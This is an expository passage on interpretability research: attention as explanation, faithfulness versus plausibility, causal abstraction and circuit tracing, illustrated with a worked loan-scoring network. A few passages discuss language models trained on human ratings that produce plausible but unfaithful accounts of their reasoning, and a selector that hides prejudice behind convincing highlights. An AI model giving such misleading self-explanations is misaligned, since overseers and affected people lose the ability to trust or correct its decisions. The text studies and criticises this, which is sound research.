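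*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful scores for words should use attention when other methods exist for that purpose. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) urges extreme care in interpreting attention patterns, and *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) did not expect the debate to end soon. The 2019 experiments used small recurrent networks, so their numbers may not hold for transformers, which stack many layers of attention. But the objection still applies to transformers, because an attention weight measures how much of a hidden state enters an average, and it takes further evidence to show that the word at that position was responsible for the output.

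### A language model with labelled concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an ambitious attempt by Guide Labs to build interpretability into a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model is a transformer that learned to write by filling in masked words, but the researchers do not use its attention weights as explanations. They score the importance of an input word by tracking how the output changes as they move from a mask to the actual word. Masks appeared throughout the model's training, so replacing a word with a mask does not create an unusual input.

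The main novelty is a concept module between the transformer and the output layer. Madsen and colleagues built a system that labelled the training text with 33,732 concepts, such as topics and tones of writing. The module has an adjustable direction for each of these, plus about three times as many unlabelled concepts that it learned by itself. It splits the score of every possible output word into three parts:

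score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + residual

The residual is whatever the concepts don't capture. In the later version of the model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute at a time, so a user can list each one with its exact contribution.

The parts would add up exactly even if every label were nonsense, because the model calculates the residual by subtraction. Madsen and colleagues recognise that an exact sum can be uninformative in practice, so they set further conditions. The concepts must lie on the path to the output and account for a stated share of it, and their labels must be accurate. The scores must also correctly predict the effects of changes the model was trained to handle, which is how the paper defines faithfulness.

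They report that concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the output, but this figure includes unlabelled concepts. If a word's score is 6, with 3 from labelled concepts, 2 from unlabelled ones and 1 from the residual, the concepts' share is 83%. The share would be the same if the labelled concepts supplied 0.5 and the unlabelled ones 4.5, but a reader would then learn very little.

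To check the labels, the researchers showed people lists of words that were unusually common in text tagged with a concept. People recognised a concept in 55% of their responses and called the words incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison of labels for 34 concepts, the system's labels scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, labels written by other people scored 3.50, and labels borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less. These results support the labels as descriptions of the text, but they don't show what the trained model's internal concepts encode. To test that, Madsen and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether the words each concept promotes match its label, and the average score was 3.77 out of 5. A concept labelled "sports" could still carry hidden information about gender, an example they give themselves.

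They also tried pushing the model towards chosen concepts as it wrote. At first, roughly a third of the concepts never activated, at any strength of push. After they trained the model further, a language model judging its output scored the presence of the concept at 1.25 out of 2. Before that training, the score had been 1.07 with a push and 0.03 without one. The labels clearly have some connection to what the model writes. However, the further training rewarded the model for responding to this kind of push, so the improvement is little evidence of what the concepts do without one.

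It is hard to measure how much the concept module lowers performance. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, about six points below the average of six open models of similar size. It beat two of them, and all six were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The models also differed in training data, so the comparison does not isolate the module's effect. Madsen and colleagues ran a better test by training smaller models with and without the module. They found a small drop in performance that did not grow with scale, though the trend is uncertain because the concept library made up most of the smallest models.

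Some trade-off between interpretability and performance remains. Removing the residual would have made the concepts account for the whole output, but in a smaller trial this reduced the model's abilities so much that the researchers kept the residual.

People can read Rudin's rule list from input to output, but they can read only the last step of Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim people can understand the whole model. A user may learn that a concept for legal writing made a certain word more likely, but the transformer that detected the legal writing is still a black box.

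## Faithfulness and plausibility

Attention weights and concept labels can look right to a reader and still give a false idea of how a model works. Researchers therefore distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Many use the definitions in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on natural language processing (NLP). It defines plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model".

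### Four explanations of the refused loan

The refused applicant wanted a large loan without security (x = 0.8, g = −1) and scored 42, below the pass mark of 50. An explanation of this refusal can be faithful, plausible, both, or neither.

| Explanation | Convincing to the applicant? | True of the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Without security, a large loan scores lower than a small one | Yes | Yes |
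| Your credit history is too short | Yes | No |
| The size of your loan and its lack of security nearly cancelled out | No | Yes |
| You applied on a Tuesday | No | No |

Most applicants would hardly believe the explanation about cancelling, because they would think of a large loan and a lack of security as two risks that add up. But the network adds 0.8 and −1, which nearly cancel, and a sum close to zero produces a low score. Of the four explanations, this is the closest to the steps the network takes.

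An explanation's plausibility depends on who hears it. The credit-history story is false whoever hears it, but a loan officer who knows that the network has only two inputs would reject it at once. In *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) include the user's knowledge and biases in their account of plausibility, and note that researchers can measure plausibility with user studies.

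Explanation methods can easily produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful, or the reverse. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations and then used to explain another model's decisions. It learns to write explanations like people's, but nothing guarantees that they match how the other model decided. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a similar gap in experiments on models that could use a misleading shortcut. Two training methods improved plausibility more consistently than faithfulness. Another made models more robust when the shortcut changed, but could lower the faithfulness score.

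### Why a convincing falsehood may be the worst case

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a prisoner will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. An absurd explanation would probably make the judge distrust the prediction, but a convincing one gives the judge no reason to look further, and the prisoner's lawyer will dispute grounds that played no part in the prediction.

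There is some evidence that this can happen. According to *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), Lakkaraju and Bastani used misleading explanations to increase 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions. ("XAI" means explainable AI.) In *HIVE* (2021), a study of explanations for image classifiers, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

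US lending law illustrates the harm that a plausible but false explanation can do. Lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) write that this rule is meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves, and to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors. A plausible but false reason defeats both purposes, because a lender could hide a decision based on race behind an innocuous reason, and an applicant could work on the wrong problem. The US consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues note that lenders must still give accurate reasons.

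### A false explanation that helps its users

An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to a model. It highlights random content words, such as nouns and verbs, when the model is right, and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People could use the highlights to judge when to trust the model, even though the highlights don't show how it reached its answer.

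Suppose the model sorts film reviews into positive and negative and gets 80 out of 100 right. A user who accepts every answer also gets 80, while one who reverses the answer whenever commas are highlighted gets all 100. The explanations were clearly useful, but the highlighted words were random every time, so the user has learned when the model makes mistakes and nothing about how it classifies a review.

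The signal doesn't have to be perfect. If punctuation appeared with 14 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones, the same user would get 72 + 14 = 86 right. But a weak correlation can make users do worse, contrary to Jacovi and Goldberg's claim that any correlation between plausibility and the model's accuracy will improve users' performance. If punctuation appeared with 10 of the wrong answers and 32 of the right ones, its rate would still be slightly higher among the wrong answers, but reversing the marked answers would leave the user with only 58 right. Their main point still holds, since a system can improve people's decisions without giving them any true information about the model's reasoning.

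### Guidelines for testing faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise researchers to state whether they are testing plausibility or faithfulness, and not to treat users' success at a task as evidence of faithfulness.

They also should not ask people to judge how good an explanation is. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. This claim is slightly too strong, since anyone can check an explanation of the loan network against the network's arithmetic by hand. But that check does not depend on whether the explanation sounds reasonable.

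The guidelines also rule out human "gold labels", the words or parts of a picture that people mark as justifying the correct answer. Researchers often score an explanation by how far it overlaps with these marks. Rizzo and colleagues mention a well-known classifier that recognised huskies by the snow around them. A faithful heat map would cover the snow and have almost no overlap with a person's outline of the dog. A method that always outlined the animal would get a perfect score and hide the fault. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) relays the same objection, that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model's accuracy rather than the explanation's faithfulness.

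Researchers still commonly evaluate explanations by their plausibility. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 papers that evaluated their method quantitatively, 68 tested plausibility, more than tested any of the review's other eleven criteria.

The last guideline is to test models that their designers call inherently interpretable in the same way as post-hoc methods. Rudin recommends such models because they provide their own explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that this is only a claim until someone verifies it. The bank's single-branch tree passes easily. The guideline matters more for a model with only one readable part, as the dispute over attention showed.

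### Three assumptions behind the tests

Any test of faithfulness needs some idea of what a model's reasoning process is and when two such processes are the same. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed definition, so they identified three assumptions behind existing tests, without endorsing them.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This holds in one direction, at least for a model that always gives the same output for the same input, because identical reasoning then leads to identical predictions. Researchers can therefore reject an explanation that implies outputs different from the model's. For example, "Large loans score lower" fails because it puts secured loans in the wrong order. If the explanation is text, researchers can use forward simulation to find out which outputs it implies. Nobody has to rate the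 explanation, but people may guess the outputs correctly from what they already know about the task rather than from the explanation.

The other half, that matching predictions imply matching reasoning, is false, because two networks can produce equal outputs by different steps. Yet some tests rely on it by classifying a method as unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. The bank's network and its single-branch tree give every applicant the same score, the network by adding and the tree by checking for security. A method that described both correctly would fail such a test.

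The *prediction assumption* is that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Robustness tests rely on this assumption. Researchers change an input slightly and reject an explanation method if the explanation changes a lot while the output stays about the same. Jacovi and Goldberg thought the assumption was more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because a proof might require checking every possible input.

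A test can wrongly suggest that an explanation is unfaithful. For example, a bank might score people only on the larger of two debts. A customer has a car loan of $5,000 and a card debt of $4,990. If the card debt grows to $5,010, the larger debt rises by only $10, but the score now depends on the card debt instead of the car loan. A faithful explanation has to change abruptly here, and a robustness test would penalize it for that change.

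The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Heat maps depend on it, as do erasure tests, which remove supposedly important words to see whether the output changes. The loan network violates this assumption. Adding security to the refused application raises the score from 42 to 58, and so does cutting the loan from x = 0.8 to x = −0.8. If these contributions were independent, making both changes would raise the score by 32 points, but a small secured loan scores 42, the same as the original application.

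In a more realistic example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that would split the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But fixing either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than fixing either of the listed problems. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

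Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that all three assumptions fail for large language models. A model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so a single pair of outputs is poor evidence about its reasoning. Removing a comma can change an answer, so it is unclear which inputs count as similar. A model may also still predict a sentiment after researchers delete every word that expresses one, because it can rely on what it learned in training.

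Failing one of these tests is therefore conclusive only when a deterministic model's outputs contradict the explanation. In that case, the explanation is wrong about something, however one defines reasoning.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that researchers mostly used these assumptions to show that a method was not faithful, and they expected that every method would eventually be shown unfaithful. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so it will deviate from that reasoning on some inputs, and anyone who looks hard enough will find them. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead.

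Like Rudin's argument against substitute models, this one is weaker for a statement about a single case, which can be incomplete and still true.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggested two ways to grade faithfulness. One is by model and task, since a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. The other is by input, since a method might be faithful for only some inputs, and people could then rely on it just for those.

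Grading by input matters a great deal in the loan example. Suppose the bank explains its scores with the formula 50 − 10x, which lowers everyone's score as size increases. The formula is exact for unsecured loans and wrong by an average of ten points for secured ones, so it is wrong by an average of five points overall. If the bank instead tells everyone that they score about 50, it is wrong by an average of five points for each kind of loan. The two explanations get the same overall grade, but only the formula is useful to our applicant. A grade should therefore come with a description of the inputs it applies to.

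Rizzo and colleagues propose a grade that covers a model's internal steps:

Φ = Σ εᵢφᵢ

For each step i of the computation, φᵢ is how accurately the explanation describes the step, and εᵢ is how much of the step the underlying evidence covers. The sum makes the idea of partial faithfulness precise, but its terms are hard to estimate. For attention, one suggestion is to set ε to the attention layer's share of the model's parameters, but a small layer can have a large effect on the output.

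Some doubt that researchers are ready to make graded claims of faithfulness. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advises them not to claim faithfulness for deep networks at all until they can establish a ground truth for comparison. Jacovi and Goldberg left it to others to define a graded measure exactly, and Shanklin and colleagues still found established measures that rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A method's grade also doesn't show whether its explanation of a particular decision is faithful, and every refused applicant is legally entitled to an accurate reason.

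### Whether explanations should aim to convince

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argued that plausibility is not a worthwhile aim, even alongside faithfulness, although they began with a problem that seems to require plausibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg studied systems with two parts. A selector highlights some words in a text, and a predictor then classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers usually call the highlights faithful because the predictor has no other input. But the selector could highlight words at the start of every positive review and at the end of every negative one, and the predictor could learn to respond to the position and ignore the words. A reader looking at the highlighted words would not guess that their position had determined the classification. When Jacovi and Goldberg gave a separate network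 only the positions of the highlights, it predicted the original system's decision more often than chance. For one system on film reviews, it did so 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They acknowledged that this does not prove that the predictors used the positions, only that they could have.

Jacovi and Goldberg thought that one possible remedy, training the selector to highlight what a person would highlight, could make matters worse. Suppose that a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but disappointingly short, and that the selector has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews. People would not give that as a reason, so a selector trained to imitate them will highlight "disappointingly" instead, and the predictor will classify the review as negative. Anyone reading the highlight would think the model had innocently misread one word and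 would not see the prejudice.

Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue. Someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was correct. They wanted "aligned" faithfulness instead, meaning that the explanation is true and that the model works the way a reader would naturally interpret the explanation.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that language models are already under this pressure. The models learn from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of human writing, and this training rewards human-sounding answers. Developers then train them further on people's ratings, and Agarwal and colleagues argue that rewarding answers that seem coherent to a rater effectively optimises for plausibility. They argue from incentives and offer no experiment that isolates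 the effect of either kind of training. Raters may reward a true explanation, but because they cannot see how the model reached its answer, their ratings do little to favour it over a false one that reads equally well.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that some users need faithful explanations, while others are better served by plausible ones. They imagine a model that predicts epilepsy from the number of days since a patient's last visit, but whose explanation cites blood counts and serotonin levels. The doctor using this model needs a faithful explanation. A student who asks for the value of 5! is better off with a plausible one, they argue, because the student wants to see that 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, even though the model may have memorised the answer.

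The student's explanation also has to be true, but of factorials rather than the model, because the student asked about factorials. A convincing but incorrect derivation would be as bad for the student as the story about blood counts is for the doctor.

In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) argue that systems should tell professionals why a recommendation makes sense, instead of or in addition to how the algorithm produced it. In their example of a medication change, current methods might report that age contributed +0.12 and blood pressure −0.08, but a clinician would rather hear the medical reasoning. They interviewed six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. These interviews can show what some professionals want, but not whether they would make better decisions with it. Meske and colleagues also accept that someone must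 ensure the explanations stay faithful. This is difficult because a system could give good medical reasons for a recommendation that actually depended on the day of the week.

### Being understood and being believed

Much of the case for plausibility is a case for explanations that people can follow. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be intelligible to be useful, and treats intelligibility and faithfulness as independent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an extreme case, in systems where one part turns a model's activation into text and another reconstructs the activation from that text. The two parts could end up using a private code, in which each word stands for an arbitrary feature of the activation, so that the text would carry accurate information about the model that no person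 could read.

Definitions of plausibility often combine persuasiveness and understandability. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines plausibility as the two together. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) says explanations should match people's expectations, partly so that people will accept them and partly so that they are easier to interpret.

But people can understand an explanation without believing it. Our applicant can follow the claim that 0.8 and −1 nearly cancel out, and will probably think it an absurd way to score a loan. That reaction is useful because it may lead someone to question the network. The doctors in the pneumonia project likewise caught the asthma problem because they could easily read the rule and found it hard to accept. If the researchers had adjusted the explanation until it matched medical opinion, they would have hidden the fault.

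People can also believe an explanation they do not understand. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which a lay person may find convincing but a doctor may recognise as nonsense. This counts against a claim in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* that plausible explanations are sufficient, though not necessary, for understanding.

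The same paper finds one use for plausibility. If explanations were convincing when the model was right and unconvincing when it was wrong, people would know when to trust the model. Jacovi and Goldberg's system of content words and punctuation meets this standard even though its explanations are random. The paper avoids this problem by assuming from the start that the explanations are reasonably faithful, and it considers plausibility only after that.

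Making an explanation simpler usually makes it less accurate. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, warned that testing explanations on people can favor explanations that match users' mistaken beliefs, and suggested working in two steps. Researchers would first build the most faithful explanation that a given format allows, such as a decision tree 40 levels deep, and then cut it down for the reader, perhaps to 10 levels. They could then measure how much accuracy each cut loses. The bank could start from the full rule, that a larger loan raises the score if it is secured and lowers it if it is unsecured, and shorten it to "large loans score lower" for an applicant who has no security to offer. The shorter rule loses no accuracy for this applicant as long as the loan stays unsecured, but the bank would have to keep the full rule for anyone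 who might offer security.

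## Matching a model's outputs or matching its internal steps

Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness refers to a model's "true reasoning process", but researchers disagree about what that process is. Some accept an explanation if it implies the model's outputs. Others also want it to describe the steps the model takes to reach them. The bank's network and its decision tree give the same scores by different steps. Two neural networks can do this too, and the difference between them is much harder to notice.

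### A second network with the same scores

Suppose that the bank trains another network on the same data and gets this one, which has three ReLU units:

score = 40 + 10[max(0, x + 1) + 2max(0, −x − g) − max(0, 1 − g)]

The first unit's output doesn't depend on whether the loan is secured. By itself, it would give every loan the score for a secured one, 40 + 10(x + 1) = 50 + 10x. For a secured loan (g = 1), the other two units both output zero, so the score stays the same. For an unsecured loan (g = −1), they output 1 − x and 2, which changes the score by 10[2(1 − x) − 2] = −20x, to 50 − 10x. These scores match the original network's for every loan the bank offers.

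For the refused applicant (x = 0.8, g = −1), the three units output 1.8, 0.2 and 2. The first unit alone would give 58, the score of a secured loan of the same size. The correction subtracts 16, which leaves 42.

An engineer can tell the two networks apart by silencing a unit, which means setting its output to zero. In the original network, the first unit was already at zero for this applicant, so silencing it leaves the score at 42. In the second network, silencing the first unit lowers the score to 40 + 10(0.4 − 2) = 24. The test works however the units are numbered, because the original network always has a unit that can be silenced without changing the score. Silencing any unit in the second network changes this applicant's score, to 24, 38 or 62 depending on the unit. The engineer could not find this difference from the bank's past applications and scores, however many there were.

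### Two kinds of faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps also match the model's internal ones. To check explanatory faithfulness, a researcher runs the explanation as an algorithm alongside the model and compares its intermediate values with the model's activations at each layer. The closer the values are to the activations over a given set of inputs, the more faithful the explanation is for those inputs.

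The explanation "add the loan's size to its security and measure how far the sum is from zero" is behaviourally faithful to both loan networks but explanatorily faithful only to the original. The explanation "score the loan as if it were secured, then correct the score if it is not" is also behaviourally faithful to both, but it describes the steps of the second network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a trained network already contains an "ur-explanation" for other explanations to match. This is an idealised account of how the network's learned internal structures turn inputs into outputs. It gives the phrase "true reasoning process" a definite meaning, provided that a network has only one such account.

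One drawback of comparing layer by layer is that a network's layers may not correspond to the steps of its computation. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, point out that the same computation can fit into one layer or spread over several. They let the investigator divide the model into parts in other ways. They call an explanation compositionally faithful if someone could use it to reconstruct what each part does, to within a chosen tolerance. An explanation that meets this condition exactly is also behaviourally faithful, because the parts together make up the whole model.

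With a tolerance above zero, small errors can add up. If an explanation of the original loan network gave each unit's output to within 0.1, its scores could be wrong by 2 points. For the second network, they could be wrong by 4 points because one unit counts double. That is enough to turn a refusal at 47 into an approval. Gauderis and colleagues accept that faithfulness, as they define it, depends on the inputs and error measure the investigator chooses.

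### Testing a proposed algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network by finding the algorithm it runs internally. Its most developed theory is causal abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) present this theory as a common foundation for the field's methods and ask when a simple algorithm that people can follow faithfully describes a network's weights and operations.

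The first step of the test is to write both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from the others. In the second loan network, the variables are the two inputs, the three units and the score. The proposed algorithm has fewer variables: a score A for the loan as if it were secured, a correction C, and a final score A + C.

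Next, the investigator matches each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network and says how to translate between them. Here, A corresponds to the first unit and equals 40 plus ten times its output, while C corresponds to the other two units together.

The investigator then performs an interchange intervention, which gives one variable the value it would have had for a different input and lets the rest of the calculation run as usual. The refused applicant has A = 58 and C = −16, while a smallish secured loan (x = −0.5) has A = 45. If the investigator replaces the applicant's A with 45, the algorithm predicts a score of 45 − 16 = 29. In the network, the same swap sets the first unit to 0.5 and leaves the others at 0.2 and 2, so the score is 40 + 10(0.5 + 0.4 − 2), which is also 29.

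If the two agree on every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The original loan network fails this test. When its first unit takes the value 0.5 from the secured loan, the refused applicant's score becomes 40 + 10(0.5 + 0.2) = 47 instead of 29. The algorithm therefore doesn't describe how that network computes its scores, even though it gives the right score for every applicant.

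A large network can't be expected to match an algorithm exactly. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers who study large language models in practice look for approximate causal abstractions. Geiger and colleagues measure how close the approximation is by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the algorithm correctly predicts the network's output.

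The main argument for studying mechanisms is that people can tell a convincing story about any system, but they can test a story about its internal steps by changing those steps and checking whether the predicted effects occur. Geiger and colleagues add that neural networks are unusually well suited to such experiments because researchers can measure and change every part of them exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

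### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind on a large language model. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company had released in October 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly continued with "Austin". It could have produced the same output by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or simply by having memorised that "Austin" tends to follow sentences like this one.

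To find out, the researchers needed components they could interpret. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement model that approximately reproduces the original's activations using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable concept. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features influenced which, removed the unimportant features, and grouped the rest by hand. In the graph for Dallas, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to make the output "Austin" more likely.

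They then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on a group of features that promotes the names of capitals, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the group that promotes capitals made the model continue with something other than a capital. One would expect both effects if the model found the state and the type of answer separately.

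In one test, the researchers ran a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland, to find the features for California. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features, and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to give that answer, since the prompt still contained "Dallas". The prediction was also specific, because a language model has many thousands of possible next words. The researchers had named and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them, so they could not have fitted the labels to the results.

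Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin, and they concluded that the model uses the two steps and a shortcut side by side. Their swap was cruder than an interchange intervention, which copies exact values from one run to another. They pushed the old features to a negative multiple of their normal level and chose how strongly to activate the new ones. Some swaps to places other than US states needed a stronger push. The experiment shows that a step representing the state affects the answer, but it does not measure how much of the model's usual answer depends on that step.

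The example is also not typical. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. Each graph also describes a single prompt, so the same steps may not explain the model's other answers.

### A graph of a substitute

The Dallas graph shows connections between features of the replacement model, not between parts of Claude itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* raises an objection much like Rudin's: researchers judge a replacement model by whether its outputs match those of the model it replaces, but it could produce the same outputs by a different mechanism. If the bank used the original network as a readable substitute for the second one, the scores would match perfectly, but the account of the steps would be wrong.

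Anthropic's replacement model has to pass a harder test than matching final answers, because it also imitates activations throughout the original model. The imitation is imperfect, so the researchers correct the differences with error terms that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns without explaining them.

The same paper offers a better reply. The researchers chose what to change by looking at the substitute, but it was the original model that answered "Sacramento". If the substitute had misrepresented the computation, it would probably have predicted effects that did not appear. This makes the objection weaker without removing it, because the features that the researchers changed still belong to the substitute. Lindsey and colleagues likewise treat their graphs as hypotheses and regard effects on the model's actual outputs as the most important evidence.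 (Some of the effects on other features were certain to agree with the graph because of how they carried out the interventions.)

Researchers may not need a substitute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are mostly readable and that the field misread the evidence as showing they were hopelessly tangled. In one older image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that most neurons in much larger models are understandable too, but calls the overall argument a working hypothesis. If it is right, the objection about substitutes matters much less, though researchers would still have to work out how the readable neurons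 combine to produce an answer.

### Several accounts of one network

Even when an account passes its tests, other accounts might pass them too. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because they had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. Several popular methods, including some that use interventions, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have not learned anything.

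Méloux and colleagues think this is partly because the evidence often fails to single out one explanation. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, testing it against explicit alternatives, and reporting how uncertain it is. The Dallas experiment tested two-step reasoning against a memorised shortcut, but not against other multi-step accounts that might also have predicted "Sacramento".

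Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply with a version of the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its best theories were not roughly true. They argue that networks predict new data so well that their internal structures probably correspond to something real. By the same reasoning, an explanation that correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer, including under interventions, is probably close to the ur-explanation. They conclude that the ur-explanation is unique.

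The argument gives a good reason to trust an explanation that has passed many demanding tests, but it doesn't show that only one explanation can pass them. The original loan network, for example, can be explained in two ways. In the first, its two units together measure how far x + g is from zero. In the second, one unit handles secured loans, outputting 1 + x, the other handles unsecured loans, outputting 1 − x, and each outputs zero for the other kind. Both explanations give the right value for every unit and every loan the bank offers, so both are perfectly faithful by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, even though the second makes the network sound much more like the decision tree.

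This kind of disagreement is fairly harmless, because both accounts are true and lead to the same predictions about any change to the units. It would matter more if two accounts fit the available evidence but led to different predictions about an experiment nobody had run yet, and the obvious remedy would then be to run the experiment.

Evidence from inside a network can also rule out many of the candidate explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count the numbers. The researchers built each algorithm into a transformer and made 100 variants of each transformer, all at least 96% accurate. They then compared pairs of models using a score that is close to 1 when the models' internal representations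 are indistinguishable. Pairs with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting model and one counting model averaged 0.01.

Researchers can use the method to determine whether two models work in the same way, but not how they work. Sun and Toneva also knew the right answers in advance, which nobody does for a large language model. But they showed that models with nearly identical behaviour can leave clearly different internal traces, so the choice between mechanisms is not arbitrary.

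### Perfectly faithful and useless

A complete record of the calculations a network performs on an input is faithful in both senses, even if it is useless to a reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation and note that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives a particular output for that input.

Explanatory faithfulness therefore can't be the only aim of mechanistic interpretability. Gauderis and colleagues add conciseness and describe the trade-off with an equation from information theory:

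length of describing the model's behaviour = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

Explanations can range from an enormously long record of every calculation, which needs no corrections, to "It is a mathematical function", which is so short that the corrections must supply all the detail. Gauderis and colleagues recommend setting a minimum level of faithfulness and then looking for the simplest explanation that reaches it.

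This rules out both extremes, but length is only a rough guide to what people understand. Compressing a computer file, for example, makes it shorter but much harder to read. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of an explanation depends on the reader, so they use the length of a description of the model's parts as a substitute that a computer can minimise. This substitute works best if the patterns that make a network easy to compress are also ones people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state a conjecture along these lines, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems, but they offer no argument for it.

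### Mappings that fit anything

Causal abstraction lets the investigator choose how to translate between the network and the algorithm, and its definition does not limit how complicated the translation may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, and under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm, so we would learn nothing about a network from its passing the test.

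The original loan network shows how this can happen. It failed the test of the as-if-secured algorithm because the swap gave a score of 47 instead of 29. But the output layer would give 29 if someone set the two units to −1.1 and 0. A ReLU unit never outputs a negative number, so no loan could produce these values. Still, a complicated enough mapping can declare that they mean "as-if-secured score 45, correction −16", and can choose other values to suit every other swap. The network would then pass the test for almost every applicant, but only because the mapping had supplied the right answers. (The exceptions are the smallest secured loan and the largest unsecured one. Both set the units to zero, so no mapping can tell them apart.)

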